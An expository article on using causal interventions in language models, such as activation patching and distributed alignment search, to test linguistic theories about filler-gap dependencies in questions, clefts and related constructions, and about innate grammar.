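# Using causal interpretability to test theories from linguistics and cognitive science

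## What it means to test a theory inside a network

Causal interpretability is a family of methods for finding out how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers change some of the numbers inside the network while it runs and see how the output changes. They usually do this to explain an AI system, but some linguists and cognitive scientists now use the same methods to gather evidence on disputes about grammar, meaning and thought that long predate neural networks. The networks they study are mostly language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

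One of these disputes concerns pairs of sentences such as "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". In both, the object of "ate" comes earlier in the sentence ("what" or "the gazelle") instead of after the verb. Linguists call the displaced phrase the filler and the empty position the gap. The second sentence is a cleft, which splits a plain statement in two to stress one part of it. As Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald explain in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), many theories of grammar treat questions and clefts as cases of one dependency, which leads us to expect that people process them in similar ways. But both constructions also have many peculiarities of their own, which is a reason to expect separate treatment. The dispute is over whether one mechanism links filler to gap in both constructions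 or each has its own.

### Why behaviour often cannot settle it

A good language model handles gaps in both questions and clefts. After "I know who the man liked", for example, it predicts that the sentence will end, and after "I know that the man liked", it predicts an object such as "him". It could do this with one general mechanism for gaps or with a separate mechanism for each construction. Its predictions might be exactly the same either way, so success on both constructions doesn't settle which it uses. Behaviour can still rule out some theories. A model that handled questions but always failed on clefts, for example, would be evidence against a single mechanism.

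Different procedures can compute the same function. Someone adding three numbers can add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Their correct answers, however many, don't show which order they used or whether they memorised the sums. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner recommend treating memorisation as the default hypothesis when judging what a language model can do, since large networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples.

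### The parts of a transformer

To look for a mechanism, researchers need to know where it could be. Nearly all recent language models are transformers, and a few of their parts matter for the cases in later sections.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information from one position to another. For every token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values according to those weights. If the query at "liked" matches the key at "who", the head moves the information in the value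 at "who" to "liked". The MLP block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the number or numbers a network computes at one place while it processes an input. That place may be a single neuron, the output of one attention head, or the whole residual stream after a given layer.

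This layout turns the question about the lion and the gazelle into one about particular places in the network. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" signals that there is a filler, and the model needs that information at "liked", so attention must carry it there. We can then ask whether the same attention heads carry it in a cleft, and whether it arrives in the same form.

### From reading a property to changing it

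The simplest way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a classifier that reads a property such as grammatical number (singular or plural) from activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show this formally with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

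Researchers therefore moved from probes to causal interventions, in which they change an activation and see whether the output changes. Much of the early work was on subject–verb agreement. In "The boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", not with the nearer noun "car". Networks were good at this by 2018, but people disagreed about why. Some thought the networks followed the structure of the sentence, while others suspected a shortcut, such as making the verb agree with the first noun.

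Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn, which is called ablation, and retested the network. Only two units, when ablated, consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to about the level of guessing. Ablating one lowered accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" from 87.2% to 54.2%, and ablating the other lowered accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" from 92.0% to 48.0%. Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit whose activity followed the main subject–verb dependency across various constructions and which had strong connections to the two number units. This is better evidence for structure than any accuracy score, because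 a device that only copied the first noun's number would not need such a unit. On easy sentences, where the verb came soon after the subject, no single ablation did much harm, because many units together also tracked the number of the most recent noun.

Ablation works best when one unit does one job, but information in neural networks is more often spread over many neurons, each with several roles. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property instead of a unit from BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the direction it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, then checked how well BERT could still predict words.

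The results showed that a probe can read information from a layer even when the model does not need it there to predict words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet deleting that information from BERT's last layer did not reduce its word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. (These figures are high because the words were visible to the model in this test.) Deleting coarse part-of-speech information, such as noun or verb, lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while deleting an equal number of random directions left it at 89.7%. The largest drop in the study, to 7.1%, came from deleting information about grammatical relations, such as subject and object. Most of that drop cannot be attributed to grammar, because the deletion removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy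 to 12.3%. The finding about phrases applies only to the last layer, since BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) left neurons in place but gave them values from another sentence. When the model read a sentence with "author", they set one neuron to the value it would have had if the word had been "authors". If the model's preference between "is" and "are" shifted, that neuron carried some of the effect of the subject's number.

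Finlayson and colleagues found two patterns in the transformers GPT-2 and Transformer-XL. When the verb came straight after the subject, the neurons' influence rose steadily towards the top layers. When anything stood in between, even a single adverb, influence peaked in the lowest and the upper-middle layers and then vanished. A third model, XLNet, showed only one pattern, perhaps because its training involved many different word orders. Finlayson and colleagues read this as two agreement mechanisms in the first two models and one in XLNet. Their other measure, how far the important neurons overlapped across sentence types, fits this reading less well. If XLNet had a single mechanism, the same neurons should have mattered across sentence types, but the overlap was smaller in XLNet than in the other models. It is not obvious which measure should decide whether two mechanisms are "the same",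 and the field still faces this problem. The more recent *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports the sharing of units as its main finding.

### Patching and causal abstraction

Finlayson and colleagues' intervention on neurons is an example of activation patching, now the basic operation in this kind of work. Millière and Buckner explain it with prompts about capitals. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores all its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which the model completes with "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany sentence again, but replaces the activation at one chosen place with the stored one from the France sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", that place carries information about the country that the model uses to answer. Repeating this for every layer, position and head shows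 where the information travels.

The sentence the model is processing is the base, and the sentence that supplies the activation is the source. The two should form a minimal pair, differing only in the property under study, or else nobody can tell which difference caused the effect. Many authors call the operation an interchange intervention, especially when they use it to test a specific hypothesis about what an activation represents.

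Such a hypothesis needs a precise form, which causal abstraction provides. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a network when it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first computes x + y and stores the result at a certain place. The researcher writes this as a small causal model with a variable for the intermediate sum, pairs that variable with the place in the network, and tests the pairing by interchange. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and let the source input be (4, 5, 6). If the chosen place holds x + y, then patching in its value from the source should change the base output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

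A result of 12 would show that the place matters, but not that it holds x + y. If it held y + z instead, the patched output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12, because every number in the source is three larger than its counterpart in the base. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, x + y predicts 12 and y + z predicts 15. The full definition rules out such coincidences by requiring agreement for all pairs of inputs. An experiment can only test a sample of pairs, so the sample has to include some for which the theories predict different outputs.

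Networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the network gives the output the simple model predicts.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a philosophical reason for studying interventions as well as ordinary runs. The paper addresses the old question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. An early answer was that one can map the system's states onto the algorithm's states so that the steps match. Critics replied that with enough freedom in the mapping, almost anything would carry out almost any algorithm. Causal abstraction also requires the mapping to correctly predict what would happen if an intermediate value were different. Scientists can check only a few such cases in a brain, but in a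 network they can set any activation to any value.

### Distributed alignment search

So far the hypothesis has located the variable in a specific part of the network, such as a neuron or a layer. But the variable may be encoded along a direction that combines several neurons, and then patching single neurons gives the wrong answer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only when both are 1. The network adds the values of its two hidden units, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. It is right on every input.

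This network represents its two inputs separately, but not in separate hidden units, because its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If the first unit stored the first input, moving 0.60 into the run on (0, 1) should make the network behave as though both inputs were 1. Instead it computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The swap succeeds when we rotate the hidden values of both runs back by 20 degrees, replace the first coordinate, and rotate the result forward again. The network then outputs "true", and its output also matches the hypothesis in every other such test.

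Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for learning the right coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. Much of the work on syntax uses its simplest version, which looks for a single direction. Call the base activation b, the source activation s, and the direction a, a vector of length one. The intervention is

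new b = b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here b·a is the dot product, which measures how much of b lies along a. The formula replaces that amount with the amount found in s.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with b = (2, 1), s = (−1, 4) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then:

- b·a = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0
- s·a = −1 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 2.6
- new b = (2, 1) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.36, 1.48)

Both numbers in b have changed, but the intervention changed the vector only along a. Along a, the new vector has the value 2.36 × 0.6 + 1.48 × 0.8 = 2.6, the same as the source. Along the direction at right angles to a, which is (−0.8, 0.6), the old and new vectors both have the value −1.0. The source had 3.2 along that direction, and the intervention did not copy it. In a real model the vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the intervention still changes only the component along a.

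DAS finds a by starting from a random direction and adjusting it over many pairs of sentences, so that after the intervention the model gives a high probability to the word that fits the source. The model's own weights stay frozen. Researchers then test a on sentences they kept out of training. They can also apply an a learned from one construction to another, and later sections call this transfer when it succeeds.

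Even with a perfect score, it can be unclear what a direction or larger subspace represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved in every test like a variable for "the one word entails the other". Closer analysis showed that it consisted of two separate representations, one for each word, and did not encode a relation between them. In another task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. There, the researchers could not break the learned variables down in this way.

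### The odds score and a comparison of methods

Researchers also need to measure how much an intervention changes the network's output. Many of the syntactic studies use the odds score, which Arora, Jurafsky and Potts define in *CausalGym* (2024). Suppose the base is "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". The score is the logarithm of the product of two ratios: the probability of "is" over "are" before the intervention, and the probability of "are" over "is" after it.

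Suppose the model first gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" 0.03, a ratio of 20. After the intervention, it gives "are" 0.40 and "is" 0.10, a ratio of 4. The score is the natural logarithm of the product of these ratios, 80, which is about 4.4. An intervention with no effect scores 0. A positive score does not necessarily mean that the model has changed its answer. If the intervention had only made the two words equally likely, the score would still have been the logarithm of 20, or about 3.0.

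CausalGym is a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks in English. Arora and colleagues used it to compare seven ways of choosing the direction a, always with the formula given above, on Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They intervened on the residual stream, took the best position in each layer, and averaged over the layers. For the model with one billion parameters the averages over all tasks were these:

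| Method | How it chooses the direction | Odds score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | learns it from the effect on the output | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | uses the weights of a classifier | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | subtracts one class's average activation from the other's | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | finds two clusters without labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis | takes the direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
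| Linear discriminant analysis | adjusts the difference in means for variation within each class | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | picks any direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS had the highest odds score at every model size. The scale is logarithmic, so the lead is bigger than it looks. With natural logarithms, a score of 10.74 means that the odds shifted by a factor of about 46,000, and a score of 3.66 means a factor of about 39.

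DAS is the only one of the seven methods that learns from the model's outputs, so it might be able to force an answer that the model would never have reached on its own. Arora and colleagues checked this by replacing the two correct words with "dog" and "give", which have nothing to do with the grammar. Selectivity, shown in the last column, is the odds score on the real task minus the score on this arbitrary one. DAS loses most of its lead on this measure, and at this size the plain probe scores higher. DAS has the strongest effect on the output of the seven, which makes it a good choice for finding out whether a direction can control the output at all, but its raw scores overstate how much grammar it has found. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, also found that its results were unstable on unfamiliar vocabulary, while those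 of plain patching were stable. A later section examines this problem.

### Marr's levels and the form of a test

When researchers say that an experiment of this sort bears on a theory of language, they usually have in mind a distinction made by the vision scientist David Marr. Marr held that a full account of any system that processes information has to cover three levels. The computational level is what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure, together with the representations it works on. The implementational level is the physical form. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a teaching page, gives the example of a cash register. What it computes is addition, with laws such as that order makes no difference. Its procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. Its physical form is wires and transistors. (The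 division is not sacred: in an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr counted four levels.)

Behavioural tests bear mainly on the computational level. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) places the search for mechanisms in networks at the algorithmic level, where the dispute about the lion and the gazelle also belongs. A transformer and a brain differ physically, but they could still share a procedure, as a cash register and a schoolchild do, or they could produce the same sentences by different procedures. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) argues that the whole framework carries over to language models, along with the experimental methods psychologists have developed at each level. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey organised around the same levels, concludes that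 current methods are still far from explaining everything the models do.

The cases in the following sections all address the algorithmic question in the same way. Each needs two theories that allow the same behaviour but imply different things about the inside of the network. For example, if one mechanism handles both questions and clefts, a direction that carries "there is a filler" in questions should also work in clefts, whereas if each construction has its own mechanism, it should not. The test is to learn the direction from questions, apply it to a sentence such as "It was clear that the man liked", which has no gap and needs an object, and check whether the model now predicts that the sentence will end.

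The test also needs a control, because a direction could make the model end its sentence for reasons unrelated to gaps. Boguraev and colleagues used two. One was subject–verb agreement, which also links distant words but leaves no gap. The other was the contrast between verbs that take an object and verbs that do not. There the model chooses between the same continuations, a full stop or "him", but the sentence has no filler. If the direction works in clefts and has little effect in the controls, a shared mechanism is the better explanation. If it works in all of them, the researchers have probably found a direction that makes full stops more likely in general. Failure in clefts is the hardest outcome to interpret, because the model may have two mechanisms, or the search may only have found a direction too closely tied to the wording of the questions.

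## Questions, relative clauses and clefts: one mechanism or several

Linguists call the link between a filler and its gap a filler-gap dependency, and neither can occur without the other. English speakers reject "It is apparent that Mary bought today", which has a gap but no filler, and "It is these snacks that Mary bought cheese today", which has a filler but no gap. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) use examples like these in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* to show that the dependency is hard to spot from a sentence's surface form. "It is these snacks that Mary bought" and "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese" start similarly, but only the first contains the dependency.

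The best reason to think that questions, clefts and similar constructions share a mechanism is that they are subject to the same restrictions. For example, a filler cannot belong to a gap inside a relative clause, so "I know what Mary bought the bag that carried" is ungrammatical. So are the cleft "It is these snacks that Mary bought the bag that carried" and the version that moves "these snacks" to the front. Linguists call structures that block this link between filler and gap islands. If each construction had its own rule, it would be odd for all the rules to have the same exceptions.

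Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, trace the idea of one abstract dependency to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1970s. They contrast it with Holger Diessel and Michael Tomasello's proposal that children begin with shallow patterns tied to particular words and only later generalise across constructions.

The two views have different consequences for learning. Howitt and colleagues point out that someone with a shared representation could apply what they learn from common constructions to rare ones, whereas someone who learns piecemeal needs enough examples of each. Children hear some of these constructions much more often than others. In recordings of one girl, Laura, from 15 to 42 months old, Zhou and colleagues counted 1,383 adult questions with an object gap (such as "Who did the professor praise?") but only 137 relative clauses with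 one.

### Mixed results from behaviour and retraining

Before 2025, most of the evidence came from the probabilities that models assign to words. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) found that LSTMs expect a gap after a filler, even when other material separates the two, and that they respect some island constraints but not others. As the previous section explained, a model could succeed in this way with one mechanism or with several.

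Howitt and colleagues therefore retrained an LSTM, adding extra clefts to its original training data of 90 million Wikipedia tokens, and tested it on clefts and three other constructions. In a second experiment they added sentences with a fronted object, such as "These snacks, Mary bought". Neither addition improved performance on the other constructions much, and they concluded that the model relied on superficial properties of its input. Zhou and colleagues later removed one construction at a time from a training set about the size of a child's language input. Their models did worse mainly on the construction that had been removed, which suggests that they learned the constructions piecemeal. However, removing main-clause questions also had a detectable effect on embedded questions and relative clauses, so the constructions were not learned entirely separately.

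Retraining can fail to reveal a shared mechanism. To handle a cleft, a model must process a filler and also recognize that "It is these snacks that" introduces one. A model that has never learned to recognize this opening will fail on clefts even if it has a perfectly general mechanism for gaps.

### Moving a gap from one construction to another

Boguraev and colleagues avoided this problem by intervening on models that already handled the constructions. They used seven constructions and paired each with a matching sentence that has no gap. The last column of the table shows how often each construction occurs in a collection of 16,622 sentences from the web.

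| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked *was* | The boy and the man liked *him* | 504 |
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked *.* | I know that the man liked *him* | 308 (both types) |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked *.* | I wonder if the man liked *him* | |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like *?* | Did the man like *him* | 82 |
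| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked *.* | It was clear that the man liked *the boy* | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked *was* | That the man liked *it* | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked *.* | Actually, the man liked *the boy* | 6 |

The words in italics are the continuations whose probabilities they compared. They also made versions with an inanimate filler ("what the man built") and versions with two clauses ("who the nurse said that the man liked").

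Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction at each layer and word position from the filler to the verb, training on 200 sentences and their partners. The training sentences came from a single construction in some runs and from all but one in others. They applied each direction to new sentences of every type and recorded the odds score of the best layer. The main results are for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter models gave similar results.

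The directions transferred to constructions left out of training. In single-clause sentences, they scored significantly higher on these constructions than on either control (subject–verb agreement and the choice between verbs with and without objects) at every position. The directions therefore did more than make full stops more likely.

Transfer also depended on the filler's animacy. A direction learned from sentences whose filler was a person worked better on other such sentences than on sentences whose filler was a thing. At the verb, where the model has to predict whether an object is coming, the average score was about 9, and the regression that Boguraev and colleagues report implies that matching animacy raised it by about 4.3. Whether the construction, such as a question or a cleft, had been in the training set made a difference of only about 0.5, which was not statistically significant.

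Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psychology. People are more likely to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard, and the effect is stronger when the words are also repeated. But some of the animacy effect may be due to pronouns. Most of the animate sentences have "him" as the alternative to a gap, and the inanimate ones have "it". A direction that makes "him" unlikely may not do the same to "it". This would matter most at the verb, just before the model predicts the next word, which is where the effect was largest.

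### Frequent and rare constructions

Transfer was stronger between some pairs of constructions than others. To find which constructions were good sources of transfer and which were good recipients, Boguraev and colleagues treated them as a network, with an arrow from each construction to every other, weighted by how well a direction learned on the first worked on the second. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, and frequent ones tended to provide more, though the second trend was weak. The researchers' explanation is that the training data contains enough embedded questions for a model to build a robust mechanism for them, but too few pseudo-clefts, so the model handles pseudo-clefts with mechanisms from similar and more frequent constructions.

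Two constructions do not fit the pattern with frequency. Relative clauses are the most frequent construction but transfer poorly to others, and topicalization is as rare as the pseudo-cleft but receives little transfer. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to dissimilarity. They classified the constructions by the kind of filler, whether the subject and auxiliary invert, what the clause is embedded under, and whether the speaker fronts the phrase for emphasis or because the grammar requires it. Constructions that matched on these features did transfer better to each other, and topicalization and relative clauses match few of the constructions they would have to transfer to or from.

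This explanation is plausible, but it is elaborate for only seven constructions. It also depends on how one describes the constructions. In the test sentences, clefts and topicalization both have "the boy" in the filler position, but Boguraev and colleagues coded the cleft's filler as a silent element. This made topicalization the only construction with a full phrase as its filler. If they had gone by the visible words, the two constructions would have had the same kind of filler, and topicalization would have looked less isolated.

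Which constructions are frequent also depends on the corpus. Relative clauses are the most common of these constructions in web text, but in the speech that Zhou and colleagues analysed, main-clause questions were about ten times as common as either relative clauses or embedded questions. A model trained on speech to children might therefore have different constructions as sources and recipients.

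The last experiment applied directions from one-clause sentences to two-clause ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked well on "who the nurse", much less well from "said" to the second "the", and well again by "liked". The model processes text from left to right, so it cannot detect the second clause before "said". Transfer is clearly above chance again at the final verb, where the gap is, although Boguraev and colleagues conclude that transfer across clauses is not strong. The two sentence types seem to differ in how the model stores the filler before it reaches the gap, which a theory on which the dependency passes through each clause in the same way did not predict.

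### The same few attention heads

Different attention heads can produce similar activations in the residual stream for two constructions. Kumon and Yanaka therefore patched individual heads and MLP blocks in the same seven constructions. Plain patching involves no training, so it cannot overfit as they found DAS did. They used a wider vocabulary, with several fillers and output words per construction, and built half of their test sentences from words and templates absent from the other half.

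In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, the same three attention heads stood out across the constructions, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. MLP blocks in the early layers process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. Completing "Paris is the capital of", a control task with a similar distance between the important words, gave a different pattern. The heads also stood out in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters, had their own shared mechanisms. The method found no common mechanism for the contexts that allow the word "any", so it does not find sharing everywhere.

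Kumon and Yanaka always patched between two sentences of the same construction, so they showed that questions and clefts use the same heads, but not that the heads carry the same information in both. Boguraev and colleagues tested that directly by moving a direction from one construction to another, but they could not identify the components responsible. The two studies are more convincing together than either is alone. They also suggest why the relative clause was isolated in the network of transfers even though, in Pythia, it used much the same heads as the other constructions. The shared heads may carry somewhat different information in different constructions.

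It is less clear that these heads are specialized for filler-gap dependencies. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by up to 1.5, the model got better at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on most filler-gap tests where it had room to improve, including tests with subject gaps, which were not used to find the heads. It also did noticeably better on islands, which fits a role in filler-gap dependencies. But it also improved on tests without gaps, such as those on quantifiers and on subject–verb agreement when another noun intervened. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may serve hierarchical structure in general. That is compatible with the weak transfer to agreement in the other study, because a head can encode the presence of a filler in one sentence and a plural subject in another, along different directions. Finding shared heads is therefore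 not enough to show that the model uses Chomsky's operation.

The Pythia developers also released copies of the models from different points in training, so researchers can follow how the mechanism forms. For embedded questions, the patching scores in the residual stream were close to their final level after 4,000 of the 143,000 training steps, but for pseudo-clefts they were still below it after 10,000. Both constructions ended up with the same mechanism, but it took longer to form for pseudo-clefts, which are rarer. (Kumon and Yanaka say that embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts, but in the counts above the ratio is about 51, and 15 is the ratio for ordinary clefts.)

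### A model with a child's worth of text

Pythia learned from far more text than anyone could hear in a lifetime. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the same DAS procedure to a small GPT-2 model from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on about 100 million words of material that children might plausibly encounter. An English-speaking child has heard roughly that many words by age 12. They examined main-clause questions and topicalization at 19 checkpoints, from 1 million to 100 million tokens.

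The odds score was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and about 3 after 10 million. It passed 8, which Desai and Nair treat as the mark of a strong mechanism, only after about 50 million. At 100 million tokens the average scores were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Matching animacy helped here as well, by about 0.7. Desai and Nair write that what the model learns about one construction generalises to other examples of it but not to other constructions. This claim is stronger than their results support. When tested on topicalization, a direction learned from questions kept nearly two thirds of the score that topicalization's own direction achieved. A direction learned from topicalization kept about three quarters when tested on questions. If the logarithms are natural, even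 the lowest score in the table means that the odds changed by a factor of about 500. Elsewhere they write that the model learns a shared representation that is sensitive to the construction, which fits the table better.

It is harder to say how much of the transfer is due to gaps, because Desai and Nair did not include the two controls that Boguraev and colleagues used. In both of Desai and Nair's constructions, the alternative to a pronoun is a punctuation mark, and they acknowledge that punctuation could be a confound.

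Desai and Nair expected the frequent construction to help the rare one, topicalization, more than the reverse, but found the opposite. This contradicts the frequency hypothesis less than it seems to, because topicalization had already benefited little from other constructions in Pythia. A pair such as embedded questions and pseudo-clefts would have been a fairer test. It is also unclear whether the asymmetry lasts. They continued the analysis up to a billion tokens (ten passes through the same text), and they write in the main text that the difference disappears, but in a figure caption that it persists and grows slightly.

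The 9.79 for topicalization may be more interesting. Topicalization is almost absent from speech to children, yet the model's mechanism for it was nearly as strong as the one for questions. A model that learned each construction entirely separately should have had very little to learn topicalization from.

### The comparison with infants

Desai and Nair compare these figures with an experiment by Perkins and Lidz (2021), in *Eighteen-month-old infants represent nonlocal syntactic dependencies*. Infants heard either questions or statements, some with an object after the verb and some without. The questions are grammatical only without the object ("Which dog should the cat hug?" but not "Which dog should the cat hug him?"), and the statements only with it ("The cat should hug him" but not "The cat should hug"). A video of moving shapes played for as long as the infant kept watching, and the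 watching time was the measure of interest.

At 18 months, the 16 infants who heard statements listened about 17 seconds longer in total to statements with an object. The 16 who heard questions listened about 9 seconds longer to questions without one. So 18-month-olds seem to know that "which dog" already counts as the object of "hug". Infants of 14, 15 and 17 months showed no significant preference.

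The BabyLM organisers treat 10 million tokens as comparable to the language experience of children between two and five. If infants have the dependency at 18 months and the model has only a weak version of it after 10 million tokens, the model seems to learn it more slowly than infants do. Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more data than a child does.

The two measurements are not on the same scale, however. The infants had to show only that they preferred one kind of sentence to another. A model could do as much with a weak mechanism, since an odds score of 3, the bottom of the range that Desai and Nair label "emerging to moderate", already means that the intervention changed the odds by a factor of about 20. Perkins and Lidz also tested only questions, not whether 18-month-olds connect questions with topicalization, so the fair comparison is with the model's scores within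 questions, not its transfer between constructions. The model may well be slower than a child, but nobody has measured both in the same way.

### Opposite lessons about innate knowledge

Filler-gap dependencies have long featured in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The argument is that children reliably arrive at the right grammar from input that is compatible with many wrong ones, so they must be born with biases specific to language.

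Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) tested models that have no such biases built in, found that they learn the dependency along with its island constraints, and took this as evidence against the argument for this part of grammar. Boguraev and colleagues are more cautious, and present their work mainly as a source of hypotheses for linguists. Desai and Nair also found a partly shared mechanism in a model with no built-in grammar, but they conclude that models of language acquisition do need language-specific biases. (They count Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, among those who question that need.)

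Both sides can be right about their own results because they address different claims. The models refute the claim that no general-purpose learner could ever get this dependency from text. But models trained on web-scale text are irrelevant to whether such a learner could get it from what a child hears. To test that, we need models like the one Desai and Nair studied.

But the model's need for more data also doesn't show that children have innate grammar. Unlike a small GPT-2, children see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak, and they may be better at learning in general. Any of these differences could explain why they need less data. Desai and Nair also studied only one model, and another design might learn faster from the same text.

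Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, come closer to testing the inference because they added biases to the models. They trained models on 10 to 50 million words and tested them on islands and three other phenomena that are standard examples in the debate. Even without the sentences that directly show the right pattern, models trained on 10 million words scored above chance on all four, with 72% on islands but only 54% on forming yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. They then gave the model one of three biases: practice on nested brackets before any English, attention that follows the grammatical structure of the sentence, or a preference for recent words that fades during training. The grammar-based attention gave the best results on general grammar tests but the worst overall on these four phenomena.

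So building in some syntax did not close the gap between models and children. A different bias might still close it, or the same one built in another way. Yang and colleagues conclude that children's efficiency requires biases beyond the ones they tried, but they do not say that these must be specific to language.

Children may also learn these dependencies in a way that falls between innate grammar and plain prediction. *Mind the gap* (Perkins, Feldman and Lidz, 2026) describes a statistical learner that uses knowledge of which verbs require an object to work out which sentences in speech to children have a displaced one. If "hug" needs an object and none follows, the learner has reason to look for it elsewhere in the sentence. A child could have learned earlier, from ordinary statements, that "hug" needs an object. Perkins and Lidz say that the infant experiment does not settle whether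 the capacity for such dependencies is inborn or develops through experience.

### What partial transfer can decide

The results for Pythia count against both an entirely separate mechanism for each construction and a single mechanism that ignores everything except fillers and gaps. If the mechanisms were entirely separate, a direction learned from questions should have done no better in clefts than in the controls. If all the constructions used that single mechanism, it should not have mattered whether the filler was a person or a thing, or which construction the direction came from.

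These results are less useful for deciding between the theories that people actually hold. Boguraev and colleagues note that almost every theory of syntax allows for exceptions, and that human grammar may be as fuzzy as the model's. Diessel and Tomasello hold that children eventually generalise across constructions, so a mature speaker should have shared structure on either view. The two views differ on how the speaker acquired that structure, and training checkpoints are better evidence about this than finished models.

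The checkpoints also fit both accounts so far. The model applied the same mechanism to embedded questions first and to pseudo-clefts later, as one would expect if learners start from frequent patterns and extend them. But a learner with a general operation from the start would show the same delay if it was slow to recognize that "Who the man liked was" contains a filler. The piecemeal account makes one sharper prediction, that for a period a direction should work well within a construction and not at all outside it. Desai and Nair report no such period. In their model, transfer between constructions grew along with the effects within each one, though it stayed weaker.

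Islands would make a better test, but none of the three intervention studies tried them. If questions and clefts share an operation, they should share its limits, so a direction learned from questions should stop working in a cleft when the gap would be inside an island.

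## Why some sentences joined by "and" resist questions

*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) tests an island. Its example is "I know what he hates art and loves", which has a clear enough meaning but sounds wrong. Most people accept "I know what he looked down and saw", although it has the same outward form, with two verb phrases joined by "and" and a gap in the second. An explanation of why the first sentence sounds wrong must also allow for the second.

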